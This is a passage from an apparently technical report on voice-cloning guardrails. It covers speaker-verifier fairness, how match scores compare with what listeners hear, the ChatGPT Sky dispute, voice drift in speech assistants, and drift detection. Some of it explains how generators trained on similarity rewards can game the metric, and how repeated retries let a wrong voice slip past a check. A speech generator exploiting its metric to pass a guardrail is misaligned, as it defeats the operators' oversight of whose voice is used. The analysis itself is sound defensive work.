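The simplest remedy is to give each group its own threshold. In Hutiri and Ding's test, the shared threshold made the detection cost 37% higher on average for groups of women than their own best thresholds would have, and 9% higher for groups of men. The average for women depends heavily on five Italian speakers, whose cost was more than two and a half times what it would have been with their own best threshold. For Indian women, a separate threshold would have reduced the cost by about a fifth, but it would still have been twice the overall cost. These gains are probably overstated, because the thresholds were chosen on the same pairs used to measure the improvement.

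In *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding*, Jain and Wang (2021) used gender- and age-specific thresholds to reduce false non-matches for some groups while keeping the false match rate at a chosen level. The thresholds depend on the speaker's group, so they also built a model that estimates gender and age from the voice. This model adds another source of error and infers personal traits of people who may not have agreed to it.

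A blocklist operator has an easier task, because it knows whom it is protecting and can set a threshold for each protected voice. Lowering the threshold for someone whose clones score low protects that person better, but it also blocks more ordinary customers who sound like them, and those customers are likely to come from the same group.

Evaluating a system with a separate threshold for each group can also make it look fairer than it is in deployment. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), the international standard for this kind of test, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends using one threshold for everyone and reporting false match and false non-match rates separately for each group. If a deployed guardrail uses separate thresholds, its evaluation report should give results at those thresholds and state how the guardrail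 assigns people to groups.

Another approach is to retrain the verifier. Qu, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Fair-Gate*, modified ECAPA-TDNN to route features linked to sex into a separate branch during training, and penalised differences in training error between men and women. They compared this model with the ordinary one and with a version trained to remove information about sex from the embedding. The table gives each model's EER, followed by its GARBE score at a 1% false match rate.

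| Model | Standard list | Extended list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.12%, 0.16 | 1.34%, 0.11 | 2.62%, 0.10 |
| Trained to remove sex | 0.98%, 0.22 | 1.25%, 0.12 | 2.57%, 0.10 |
| Fair-Gate | 0.92%, 0.26 | 1.11%, 0.05 | 2.25%, 0.07 |

Fair-Gate made fewer errors than the ordinary model on all three lists and was fairer on the two large ones. It was less fair on the standard list, though that list has too few women for a reliable comparison. Removing information about sex did not improve fairness on any list, which makes sense because pitch and resonance also help identify a person.

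Even with Fair-Gate, women had slightly more errors of both kinds on the hard list. The false match rate was 1.07% for women and 0.96% for men, and the false non-match rate was 4.49% for women and 3.80% for men. (These labels reverse the paper's column headings, which appear to be swapped, since the threshold fixed the overall false match rate at 1%.) The method relies on a classifier to label each training speaker as male or female. It doesn't directly address accent, age or speech disorders, and extending it to them would require labels that most speech collections lack.

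## Does a match score agree with what listeners hear?

A match score agrees only roughly with what listeners hear. Verifiers are good at identifying whose voice a generator copied, but listeners often don't hear that person in the copy. In the largest published comparison, listeners judged a voice clone and a real recording of the same person to come from different people in 41% of responses. Whether matching such a clone to that person counts as an error depends on how the guardrail's rule defines a person's voice.

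### Three meanings of "the same voice"

The rule "never speak in this singer's voice" could forbid the generator from copying the singer's speech. It could instead forbid any clip whose match score is too high, meaning that its speaker embedding is too close to the singer's. Or it could forbid any clip that listeners think is the singer.

For a good recording of the singer, all three usually give the same answer. They can come apart for a soundalike and for a poor clone, as in this made-up example:

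| Clip | Who supplied the voice | Match score with the singer | Whom listeners hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor who naturally sounds like the singer | The actor | Moderate | The singer |
| A poor clone of the singer | The singer | High | Somebody else |

A blocklist meant to prevent deception should stop the actor's clip but could let the poor clone through. If the blocklist is meant to give the singer control over copies of their voice, it should stop the clone and could let the actor's clip through. With these scores, a threshold set between the two clips would block only the clone, which gives the singer that control but does not prevent the deception.

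The scores in the example are realistic because what listeners hear plays no part in training a verifier.

### Listeners often hear a clone as someone else

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures who speak American English. For each judgment, a listener heard a reference recording and then a second clip, and answered whether the same person was speaking. The recordings averaged about 12 seconds. When the two clips came from different people, those people shared a gender, age bracket and broad accent group, which made the task harder than comparing random strangers. Some clips were voice clones made with Sonic 3, a commercial generator from Cartesia.

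| Second clip | Share of "same speaker" answers |
|---|---|
| Another part of the reference recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A recording of a different person | 26% |
| A clone of a different person | 27% |

Listeners also rejected 31% of pairs of real recordings of the same person, so cloning added only about ten percentage points. Most of the 41% reflects how hard it is to match unfamiliar voices. Tang and Groh asked listeners to pick the reference speaker's name from four options, and in 78% of judgments the listeners chose a wrong name or said they didn't know. Fans or relatives of the speaker would probably be better at accepting an unusual real recording and noticing a poor clone.

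The listeners' answers also changed gradually. Tang and Groh mixed the cloned voices of two people in varying proportions and asked whether the result was the reference speaker. Listeners answered "same" 24% of the time when that speaker made up at most 10% of the mix, 37% when the speaker made up about half, and 50% when the speaker made up more than 90%. Listeners didn't switch from hearing one person to hearing the other at any particular proportion, so any threshold imposes a cutoff that is absent from their answers.

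Verifiers matched clones to their sources far more consistently than listeners did. ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 4.6% on the pairs that included a clone, so at that threshold it would fail to match about 18 of the 400 clones with the person they copied. For 104 of the clones, most listeners heard a different person. Even if all 18 were among those 104, the verifier would match at least 85 clones with their sources that most listeners heard as someone else. Each clone had only about ten judgments, so the majorities are somewhat unreliable, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause.

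An allowlist check on a cloned preset voice could therefore pass answers that many users hear as a different speaker. A blocklist check would stop some clones that wouldn't fool most people. Those blocks are false alarms only if the rule is meant to prevent deception.

### Accurate verifiers are not always closer to listeners

Tang and Groh compared the scores of 11 speech models with the share of listeners who answered "same" for each pair. No model could predict that share perfectly, because it depends partly on which listeners heard the pair. Tang and Groh repeatedly split the listeners into two random groups, compared the groups' answers, and estimated that a perfect model could account for about 70.5% of the variation between pairs. The best of the 11, an older verifier called resemblyzer, accounted for 43%, or 61% of that maximum.

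Six of the models were dedicated verifiers:

| Verifier | EER on human recordings | EER with clones | Share of explainable variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| resemblyzer | 12.0% | 15.2% | 61% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.6% | 4.6% | 59% |
| TitaNet | 1.6% | 3.0% | 58% |
| WeSpeaker | 1.5% | 3.5% | 56% |
| RawNet3 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 54% |
| x-vector | 11.1% | 16.0% | 51% |

Resemblyzer's EER on human recordings was over six times that of four other verifiers, yet its scores agreed with listeners as well as any of theirs. It agreed slightly more than ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet, but the difference is too small to be reliable. Larger differences in accuracy do matter. Four general speech encoders not trained to tell speakers apart had EERs of 26% to 32%, and all agreed with listeners less than any dedicated verifier did.

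The 61% figure depends heavily on the mixed voices, which made up 8,100 of the 9,800 pairs. Without them, the correlation between resemblyzer's scores and listeners' answers rises from 0.66 to 0.80, and on human recordings alone it is 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from the easy distinction between pairs with the same speaker and pairs with different speakers. The scores are weaker at the finer distinction an operator needs to predict which clones people will accept. Among clones paired with their own source, the correlation was 0.51 for resemblyzer and 0.45 for ECAPA-TDNN, or about 45% and 35% of the explainable variation by the same calculation as before.

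Resemblyzer agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the other listeners on 73%. The comparison isn't exact, because each person heard only some of the pairs. Still, for a company that wants to know what most people would hear, a verifier's score could be more useful than one employee's opinion, and a panel of listeners would be better than either.

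### The same score means less on synthetic speech

Tang and Groh also tested whether a match score means the same thing for human and synthetic speech. They fitted a straight line to the 900 pairs of human recordings to predict the share of "same" answers from the match score, then applied that line to the 8,900 pairs with a clone or a mixed voice.

The line fitted to human speech was a worse fit for the synthetic pairs with every model. With Resemblyzer, it explained 30% of the variation in listeners' answers, compared with 38% for a line fitted to the synthetic pairs. With x-vector, the figures were 14% and 31%. The slope was also steeper on human speech for every model, by 13% for ECAPA-TDNN and 64% for x-vector. At high match scores, listeners accepted the synthetic voice less often than the line fitted to human speech predicted.

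Suppose an operator sets the threshold for generated speech at the score where 70% of listeners accept two human recordings as the same person. Fewer than 70% would probably accept a clone with that score. That threshold would be too lenient for an allowlist check meant to ensure that users hear one consistent voice.

The size of this effect may be specific to Cartesia's generator. Tang and Groh repeated the test with a second generator, CosyVoice 2, on 60 pairs from ten new speakers, each matched with a public figure who sounded similar. The slope was again steeper on human speech for all six dedicated verifiers, but the sample was too small to rule out equal slopes.

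An operator can reduce the problem by calibrating scores on listeners' judgments of synthetic speech. When Tang and Groh fitted a curve to judgments of both kinds of speech, ECAPA-TDNN's estimated probability that most listeners would answer "same" was off by about two percentage points on average. Calibration makes the score easier to interpret, but two clips with the same score can still differ in how convincing they sound.

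### Why training can pull scores away from hearing

Developers of speech generators often use match scores in place of listeners, and tend to assume that the most accurate verifier best estimates how similar two voices sound. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*. They trained verifiers using all 35 combinations of five model set-ups and seven training objectives (the quantities that training tries to improve), training each combination three times.

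The results were compared with ratings from VoxSim, a collection in which 13 listeners rated pairs of recordings from 1 to 6 for how similar the speakers sounded. The comparison included only the 16,905 pairs with different speakers, because with same-speaker pairs included, a score of 1 for the same person and 0 for anyone else would have a rank correlation of 0.715 with the ratings without measuring how similar the voices were.

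Across the 35 combinations, EER was almost unrelated to agreement with listeners. The rank correlation was +0.07, where 1 means the two measures put everything in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. These verifiers were all fairly accurate, with EERs between about 1% and 6%, so the result does not conflict with the poor performance of general speech encoders in VIPBench.

The training objective mattered much more. Many verifiers, including the usual version of ECAPA-TDNN, learn by classification. Training gives every speaker a central point and moves each recording's embedding towards its own speaker's point and away from the others by a set margin. In prototypical training, the model instead averages the embeddings of some of a speaker's recordings and learns to place another recording from that speaker closer to this average than to any other speaker's.

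Chen and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN with the usual objective and with a prototypical one. The prototypical objective raised the rank correlation with listeners' ratings from 0.11 to 0.41 without reducing accuracy, as the equal error rate (EER) was 1.47% in both cases. Prototypical objectives gave the best agreement with listeners in all five set-ups.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how widely each model spreads speakers out. They averaged the embeddings of each of 1,251 speakers and measured how much these averages varied in each independent direction. If those variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimensionality is:

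d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If speakers vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the effective dimensionality d is 3. If one direction has 90% of the variation and the other two have 5% each, d is about 1.2, because the two smaller directions add little. An embedding with 192 numbers can therefore have an effective dimensionality much lower than 192.

ECAPA-TDNN's effective dimensionality was 75 with the usual classification objective and 33 with the prototypical one. Across all 35 combinations, effective dimensionality had a rank correlation of −0.95 with listener agreement, so the models that spread speakers over fewer directions matched listeners better. A plausible reason is that people judge resemblance by a few broad qualities of a voice, whereas a classifier benefits from any detail that separates two speakers, even one that barely affects how alike they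 sound.

To check this explanation, Chen and colleagues tested ECAPA-TDNN with shorter embeddings. With a classification objective that had given the worst agreement, cutting the length from 192 numbers to three raised the rank correlation from 0.08 to 0.74, but it also raised the EER from 1.6% to 20.5%. This supports a causal link, though such a severe cut changes more than the number of directions. A verifier with that error rate would be useless for a consent check. People had a similar EER, 17.7%, on VoxSim in an earlier test, so a verifier that fully matched their judgments would also make their mistakes.

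VIPBench offers some independent support. For pairs of different people, Tang and Groh compared each model's similarity ranking with the listeners' ranking. Resemblyzer, which is also trained by comparing recordings with speaker averages, had the highest rank correlation, at 0.54. The four verifiers trained by classification with a margin had correlations between 0.34 and 0.39, with ECAPA-TDNN the lowest. The models also differ in design and training data, so this comparison is less controlled than Chen and colleagues' experiment.

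The VoxSim ratings covered pairs of different human speakers and no clones, with about two ratings per pair, so they are most relevant to soundalikes. A blocklist operator who wants to catch voices that listeners would confuse with a celebrity's has good reason to try a prototypical verifier, but would have to test separately whether it also predicts which clones sound convincing.

### What similarity scores leave out

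Some of the disagreement arises because embeddings contain little information about how a person speaks. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tried to predict measurable features of a recording from seven kinds of embedding. They predicted average pitch and several measures of voice quality well, but had little success with speaking rate, the length of sounds, or how much pitch and loudness varied.

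A clone could therefore score highly with the right pitch and tone but the wrong rhythm. Listeners who don't know the speaker might miss the error, which is a weakness of listening tests with unfamiliar voices. Someone who knows the speaker well might notice it at once.

Carbonneau and colleagues propose a separate measure of rhythm, which compares how long speakers hold different types of sound. The average distance was 2.2 between two sets of recordings from one person, and 18.4 between people who spoke at nearly the same speed. The measure clearly captures something specific to the speaker, but the researchers did not test whether it predicts listeners' judgments.

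Factors other than the speaker's identity also affect match scores. Carbonneau and colleagues compared two groups of recordings from the same speaker. A verifier should be unable to tell the groups apart, giving an EER of 50%, so a lower EER means that something besides identity is affecting the scores. The table shows their results for ECAPA-TDNN and for resemblyzer, the model that agreed most closely with listeners in VIPBench.

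| Difference between the groups | ECAPA-TDNN | resemblyzer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Short clips in one, long clips in the other | 34% | 34% |
| Moderate background noise in one | 34% | 15% |
| Stronger high frequencies in one | 47% | 7% |
| Weaker high frequencies in one | 38% | 1% |

Resemblyzer separated the duller recordings from the originals almost perfectly, although listeners would still recognise a familiar voice through a slightly dull loudspeaker. When Carbonneau and colleagues corrected the tonal balance before comparing the groups, the EER returned to about 50%, or chance, for both verifiers. Resemblyzer's good agreement with listeners in VIPBench may therefore depend on the recordings having a similar tonal balance.

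A blocklist operator who uses old interviews as references could make the comparison fairer by first matching the clips' tonal balance and length.

### Was ChatGPT's Sky voice Scarlett Johansson's?

In May 2024, Scarlett Johansson objected that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five preset voices, sounded "eerily similar" to her own. She had voiced an AI system in the film *Her*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had twice contacted her about lending her voice to ChatGPT. He had also posted the word "her" on the day OpenAI demonstrated the new version.

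According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), Sky's voice belonged to another professional actress speaking naturally. OpenAI received more than 400 submissions in May 2023 and recorded the chosen actors that June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson in September, and she declined. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports this account. The newspaper reviewed short recordings of the actress's first voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. The public evidence therefore strongly suggests that someone other than Johansson supplied the voice.

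The match scores are harder to interpret. For NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), researchers at Arizona State University used several models that measure vocal similarity to compare ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices, but Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher still. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that Johansson's voice and Sky were "similar but likely not identical". Sky was slightly higher in pitch, less breathy and more expressive, though the estimated vocal tract length was the same for both.

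Johansson's voice was closer than those of 98% of 600 people, which leaves roughly a dozen who were closer. The ranking does not establish whether her score would pass a verifier's threshold. It is also not strong evidence of deliberate imitation. A random actress would have only about a 2% chance of ranking so high, but the researchers tested Johansson because people had already noticed a resemblance.

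In a second analysis, the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia found no evidence of a match between Sky and Johansson, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024). DeepMedia's chief executive, Rijul Gupta, thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned her voice, but cautioned that no system is perfect. The two results are compatible, since a voice can be among the closest 2% and still fall below the threshold for a match. Without DeepMedia's score and threshold, we can't tell how close the decision was.

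Listeners' perceptions are the least well measured part of the case. Many people thought Sky sounded like Johansson, but Altman's post and the film could have suggested the comparison to them. A fair test would have played recordings of Sky, Johansson, the actress who voiced Sky and other similar speakers to people who didn't know about the dispute.

An allowlist check would have passed Sky as an approved voice, and a consent check would have passed it because the actress had agreed to supply it. A blocklist check protecting Johansson would have blocked Sky only if the threshold was low enough. A threshold that low would have stopped the actress from licensing her natural voice, and could also have raised alarms for Hathaway and Russell if they were on the list. OpenAI withdrew Sky out of respect for Johansson's concerns, while maintaining that the voice was not hers.

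American law on voice rights gives considerable weight to whom listeners recognise. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to pursue a claim over an advertisement sung by a soundalike, although none of the singing was hers. *Lehrman v. Lovo* concerns both the source of a voice and its recognition. Two voice actors allege that the company Lovo bought recordings from them for limited internal purposes, then sold clones of their voices under invented names. The judge's ruling on whether the case could proceed dismissed most of the trademark and copyright claims but allowed claims under New York's civil rights law (Oetken, 2025, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*). The court treated a voice clone as a recognisable representation of a person's identity, according to a law firm's summary (Loeb & Loeb, 2025, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*). In Congress, the NO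 FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. In disputes like these, a match score could be evidence of whose voice a company copied, but could not establish on its own whom the public would recognise.

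## Why is a speech generator hard to police?

A speech generator can imitate almost any voice in its input, which may contain voices besides the approved one. When it switches to the wrong voice, the speech usually sounds as fluent as before. Match scores could reveal the change, but they are hard to interpret, partly because developers use the same kind of score to train generators and select their output.

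### How a generator gets its voice

Many recent generators work by continuing audio. A codec, a program that compresses sound, divides speech into short frames and represents each frame as a set of codes. The generator predicts the next frame's codes from the text and the earlier frames, and the codec turns them back into sound. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes an open voice assistant from NVIDIA that uses 80-millisecond frames.

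The operator can set the voice with a reference clip. NVIDIA's assistant needs three seconds of speech, which the system places at the start of the sequence as though the assistant had already spoken it. The generator then continues in that voice. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another open assistant that starts from a few seconds of reference speech and its transcript.

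Some generators, such as the one described in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), take the text along with a speaker embedding computed from the reference speech. A preset voice may need no reference clip if developers have trained it into the model. Qwen3-Omni, the open assistant whose voice drifted after fine-tuning, has presets that a developer selects by name.

A generator that continues audio can also pick up a voice that nobody chose. In most recordings, the next moment of speech comes from the person who was just speaking, so a model that learns to predict speech also learns to continue in the same voice. A conversation has at least two voices, and the model can continue the wrong one. This may be why GPT-4o sometimes answered in the user's voice.

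An assistant's design affects the risk that it will copy the user's voice. In NVIDIA's system, one part processes the user's speech and writes the answer, and a separate part speaks it. The speaking part receives only the text, some control signals and its own earlier audio, so it has no sample of the user's voice to copy. In Qwen3-Omni, the speaking part also receives internal signals from the part that processes the user's speech, and these can carry information about how the user asked the question. Chroma has a similar connection between the two parts.

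### Fluent speech can be in the wrong voice

A speech generator can drift from its assigned voice even when it never receives the user's voice. NVIDIA tested the speaking part of its assistant over four consecutive turns, using voices that were not in its training data. Average similarity to the reference voice fell from 0.757 on the first turn to 0.685 on the fourth. Over the same turns, an automatic estimate of listeners' sound-quality ratings barely changed, from 4.380 to 4.376 out of 5, and the share of wrong words rose only from 2.0% to 2.2%. An operator monitoring only sound quality and word accuracy would have seen little sign of the drift.

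Human ratings may not reflect a difference in voice either. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* (2026) proposes a way to make a generator called VoXtream2 more stable on long texts. The change raised similarity from 0.659 to 0.759 and cut the word error rate from 8.6% to 3.6%, yet listeners gave both versions the same average quality rating, 4.03.

Chen and colleagues asked listeners to compare Chroma with ElevenLabs. Listeners found ElevenLabs more natural in 57% of comparisons and Chroma in 24%. When asked which clip sounded more like the reference speaker, they chose ElevenLabs 42% of the time and Chroma 41%. In a small further test of 50 judgments, listeners found ElevenLabs more natural than real human recordings 92% of the time. Naturalness is therefore a poor guide to whether a clip is in the right voice, because even the real speaker can sound less natural than a generator.

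### How much do voices drift?

The two most useful drift measurements come from NVIDIA's assistant and the Qwen3-Omni fine-tuning study. Each row of the table compares the same voice under two conditions. Scores cannot be compared between the two studies.

| System and voice | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's assistant, voices not in training | 0.757 (first turn) | 0.685 (fourth turn) |
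| NVIDIA's assistant, voices in training | 0.785 (first turn) | 0.778 (fourth turn) |
| Original Qwen3-Omni, preset voice Aiden | 0.993 (typed questions) | 0.994 (spoken questions) |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, new English voice | 0.995 (typed questions) | 0.81 (spoken English questions) |

In NVIDIA's test, real recordings of speakers who weren't in the training data had an average similarity of 0.830. The generator's imitation started 0.073 lower, and the gap had doubled by the fourth turn. Voices from the training data drifted much less. A company with a few preset voices can train its generator on them, but a cloning service receives new voices every day and should expect more drift.

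The Qwen3-Omni result had a different cause. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* describes fine-tuning the model on one Chinese speaker and one English speaker. When users asked questions aloud in English, the English voice drifted towards the Chinese speaker's. The model seems to have linked each voice more to the language of the prompt than to the developer's voice selection.

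Further experiments support that explanation. In repeated runs with one speaker per language, 59 of 60 answers to spoken English questions were closest to the Chinese speaker's voice, and training for longer did not help. The drift disappeared with two women and two men per language when each speaker had as many training steps as before. When each speaker had half as many steps, both English women's voices drifted to a Chinese woman's, but the men's voices did not drift.

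This kind of drift could get past an allowlist check that accepts any approved voice, because the developers had also added the wrong voice on purpose. To catch it, the check would have to compare the voice in each answer with the one selected for that conversation. The drift would also be easy to miss in testing, since answers to typed questions and to spoken Chinese questions stayed in the right voice.

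Drift also builds up in long recordings. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes tests on speech lasting up to about an hour and concludes that gradual drift, rather than wrong words, is the main obstacle at that length. In ordinary cloning mode, voice similarity on the longest texts diverged from that on shorter ones after only a few minutes. Having the generator continue directly from existing audio, which is also how it can pick up a stray voice, made the voice more stable but did not always stop the decline.

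A generated voice can match its reference at first and drift away from it later. *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (2026) reports that a setting which made the generator follow its reference more strongly could raise similarity near the beginning but also increase the risk of drift later. A single score for a whole recording can miss gradual drift, so an operator would need to score segments separately, even though speaker verification makes more errors on short clips.

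Some apparent drift in a generated voice comes from the measurement. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) cuts long recordings into two-second pieces and compares each with the reference. Similarity declined over time for every generator, but also for recordings of real people. An operator should therefore subtract the decline in real speech before attributing drift to the generator.

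A guardrail also needs a reference from outside the conversation, in case the assistant starts in the wrong voice. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) describes a test that takes the first minute of each ten-minute conversation as the reference and scores later speech against it in pieces of about three seconds. This is a sensible way to study drift, but it wouldn't catch a voice that was wrong from the start.

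### Detecting a change of voice

Huang and colleagues' drift detector, which needs no outside reference, reached 89.5% accuracy in its best version. It splits each clip into three segments, measures the similarity between neighbouring segments, and uses a general-purpose AI model to decide from those two numbers whether the voice has changed. The researchers built 128 test clips from synthetic speech. In half of them the speaker changed, either abruptly or by fading gradually from one voice into another. The other half included difficult cases with added noise or altered speed and pitch.

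A simple threshold that flagged any clip with a similarity below 0.90 did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.62 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Because half the clips contained a change, flagging every clip would have scored 0.67. Similarity scores for changed and unchanged clips overlapped, with some unchanged clips scoring as low as 0.77.

These results probably understate what a dedicated verifier could do, since the embeddings came from a general speech encoder. The test may also have made detection easier than it would be in practice, because both speakers are briefly audible at once in a fade between two recordings, whereas a drifting generator produces one voice that changes.

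In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system can notice when the voice changes in one turn of a dialogue. They took 606 dialogues from television, meetings and other sources, and used five turns by one speaker from each. They made two altered versions of each dialogue, converting one turn to the voice of either someone of the other gender or a similar speaker. The table shows how often three systems judged each version correctly. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to unchanged and altered dialogues, so guessing would score 50%.

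| System | Unchanged | Other gender | Similar speaker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN embeddings | 36.0% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 61.7% |
| WavLM embeddings | 91.8% | 38.4% | 37.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.6% | 39.3% | 64.7% |

The two embedding methods made opposite mistakes at the same threshold, 0.4. With ECAPA-TDNN, the system raised false alarms on almost two-thirds of the unchanged dialogues. With WavLM, it missed more than 60% of the changes, even when a man's voice replaced a woman's or the reverse.

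The embeddings were much better at relative judgments. When Lee and colleagues offered three candidates for a missing turn, ECAPA-TDNN picked the right one 99% of the time and WavLM 93%. The embeddings therefore contained useful information about the speaker, and much of the trouble lay in choosing a threshold that worked for every dialogue. An allowlist check could instead compare how close a clip is to the selected preset and to the other voices it might drift towards. It would still need a threshold for unexpected voices, such as the user's.

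Most of the general-purpose audio models that Lee and colleagues tested became worse at detecting a changed voice when they were also given a transcript of what the other people in the dialogue had said. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's detection of gender changes fell from 70% to 3%. The models seem to have treated a coherent conversation as evidence of a consistent speaker. These are all older models, and current ones may do better, but a guardrail that uses such a model should probably give it the audio without the transcript.

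### The same score can mean different things

The opposite errors in SpeakerSleuth show why operators can't compare scores from different embedding models. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) measures the output of three generators with four embedding models. Two of the embedding models consistently placed one generator's voices further from the real speakers, often by a large margin, but results across all four were not fully consistent. Changing the embedding model can therefore change how generators rank as well as the size of their scores.

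To interpret a score, Carbonneau and colleagues recommend comparing it with scores between real recordings of the same person, using the same embedding model.

Even that comparison needs care, because the codec alone can lower the similarity score. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* reports that passing real speech through Mimi, a widely used codec, reduced its average similarity from 0.832 to 0.754. An operator whose generator uses this codec could pass the reference recordings through it first, so that both sides of the comparison have the same distortion.

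### High scores can reflect the metric

Developers often train generators to achieve high match scores. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* describes generating several versions of each sentence and rewarding the model for accurate words and for similarity between the speaker embeddings of the output and the reference. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar reward from a verifier based on WavLM. In *SwanVoice* (2026), similarity makes up half of the reward:

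reward = ½ × (e^(−WER) + s)

Here WER is the error rate in the sounds and tones of the speech, and s is the match score with the reference clip. Under this formula, raising the match score from 0.70 to 0.80 increases the reward as much as reducing the error rate from about 10.5% to zero. The formula therefore strongly favors whatever raises the match score.

Much of what raises the speaker-similarity score will also make the voice sound more like the target speaker to a listener. But embeddings leave out some features of a voice, such as rhythm, and respond to others that have little to do with identity, such as background noise. Training can exploit both weaknesses. A guardrail that uses the same embedding model would then judge the generator's output by the measure the generator was trained to maximize. A different embedding model would be a better check, although models trained on the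 same recordings may share some weaknesses.

Selecting output by its score has a similar effect. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025) describes a system that generates artificial dialogues and flags any turn whose similarity to the same speaker's previous turn is below 0.9. If a developer discards and regenerates the flagged turns, the remaining turns will all score well, including any that passed by luck.

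A guardrail that retries after each alarm is more likely to let a wrong voice through the more retries it allows. Suppose a generator is stuck in a wrong voice, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An operator can limit this risk by allowing only one or two retries before switching to a different generator or a recorded message.

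Chroma 1.0 shows that a score can be high without such training. Chen and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.81 between its output and the reference clips, compared with a human baseline of 0.73. They call this an improvement of about 11% and credit Chroma with capturing fine details of the speaker's voice.

A generator can't sound more like a person than that person does, so a score above the human baseline must have another cause. It is probably that real recordings of one person differ in microphone, room and mood, while a generator that starts from a single clip can copy all of these along with the voice. The researchers suggest that Chroma's higher sampling rate may also have helped. Chroma's training did not directly reward match scores. In NVIDIA's tests, another generator, Chatterbox, also scored higher than real recordings, at 0.887 against 0.830.

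Chroma and ElevenLabs were almost tied on similarity in the listening test, so the test doesn't show an advantage to match the score. Chen and colleagues argue that listeners favoured ElevenLabs because it sounded more natural, which hid Chroma's closer match to the speaker. That is possible, but the 92% preference they cite comes from a test of naturalness alone, so it doesn't establish that naturalness affected judgments of similarity.

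For an allowlist check, a high score against one clip is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. An operator could compare the output with several recordings of the approved voice, made under different conditions and not used to prompt the generator. A real match should score well against most of them.

### Verifiers can also score clones too low

In other tests, clones score below real recordings of the same person. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* examines whether TitaNet, a verifier trained only on human speech, can tell the two apart. The test used video-call recordings of 46 people and a voice conversion system, which changes the voice in a recording while keeping the words and delivery. About two minutes of each person's real speech served as a reference, and TitaNet scored other real recordings and clones against it.

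The average AUC was 0.98. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clone, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On a separate collection of real clips of 58 public figures and fakes made with unknown generators, TitaNet's AUC was 0.91 and ECAPA-TDNN's was 0.79.

Differences between the tests may explain the apparent contradiction with the Chroma result. The researchers scored Chroma's output against the same short clip it imitated. The TitaNet test compared clones with an average over two minutes of speech, so the peculiarities of any one clip mattered less. The real recordings may also have had an advantage, because they came from the same video calls as the enrolment speech and probably shared its microphone and room. Whether clones score above or below real speech depends on the generator, the embedding model and the reference.

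An AUC of 0.98 describes the order of the scores, not how many fall above a threshold, so it does not mean that a guardrail would miss 98% of clones. If real recordings scored around 0.9, clones around 0.7 and other people around 0.1, the AUC could be close to 1, yet a threshold of 0.5 would match every clone to the right person.

A blocklist check can miss clones if the operator sets the threshold close to the range for real speech. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) gives typical scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for real recordings of one speaker and an average just above 0.55 for clones. On those figures, a threshold of 0.6 would look reasonable in a test on human recordings because it would recognise most real speech from a protected person, but it would let through a clone that scored 0.57. A threshold of 0.5 would catch that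 clone but cause more false alarms.

An allowlist check has the reverse problem. If its reference is a human recording of the actor behind a preset voice, the generated version may score low and cause false alarms. The operator can avoid this by using generated speech in the approved voice as the reference.

Synthetic references may help a blocklist too. When *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* enrolled people from clones of their own voices, TitaNet matched other clones that sounded like them, even when someone else had supplied the original speech. This was a failure there, because the paper's aim was to identify the person controlling a cloned voice, but it is the desired result for a blocklist, whose rule concerns how the voice sounds. An operator could therefore enrol a protected person with output from its own generator as well as with real recordings. Creating those clones may itself require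 permission, and the references could become outdated when the generator changes.

### Making the generator forget a voice

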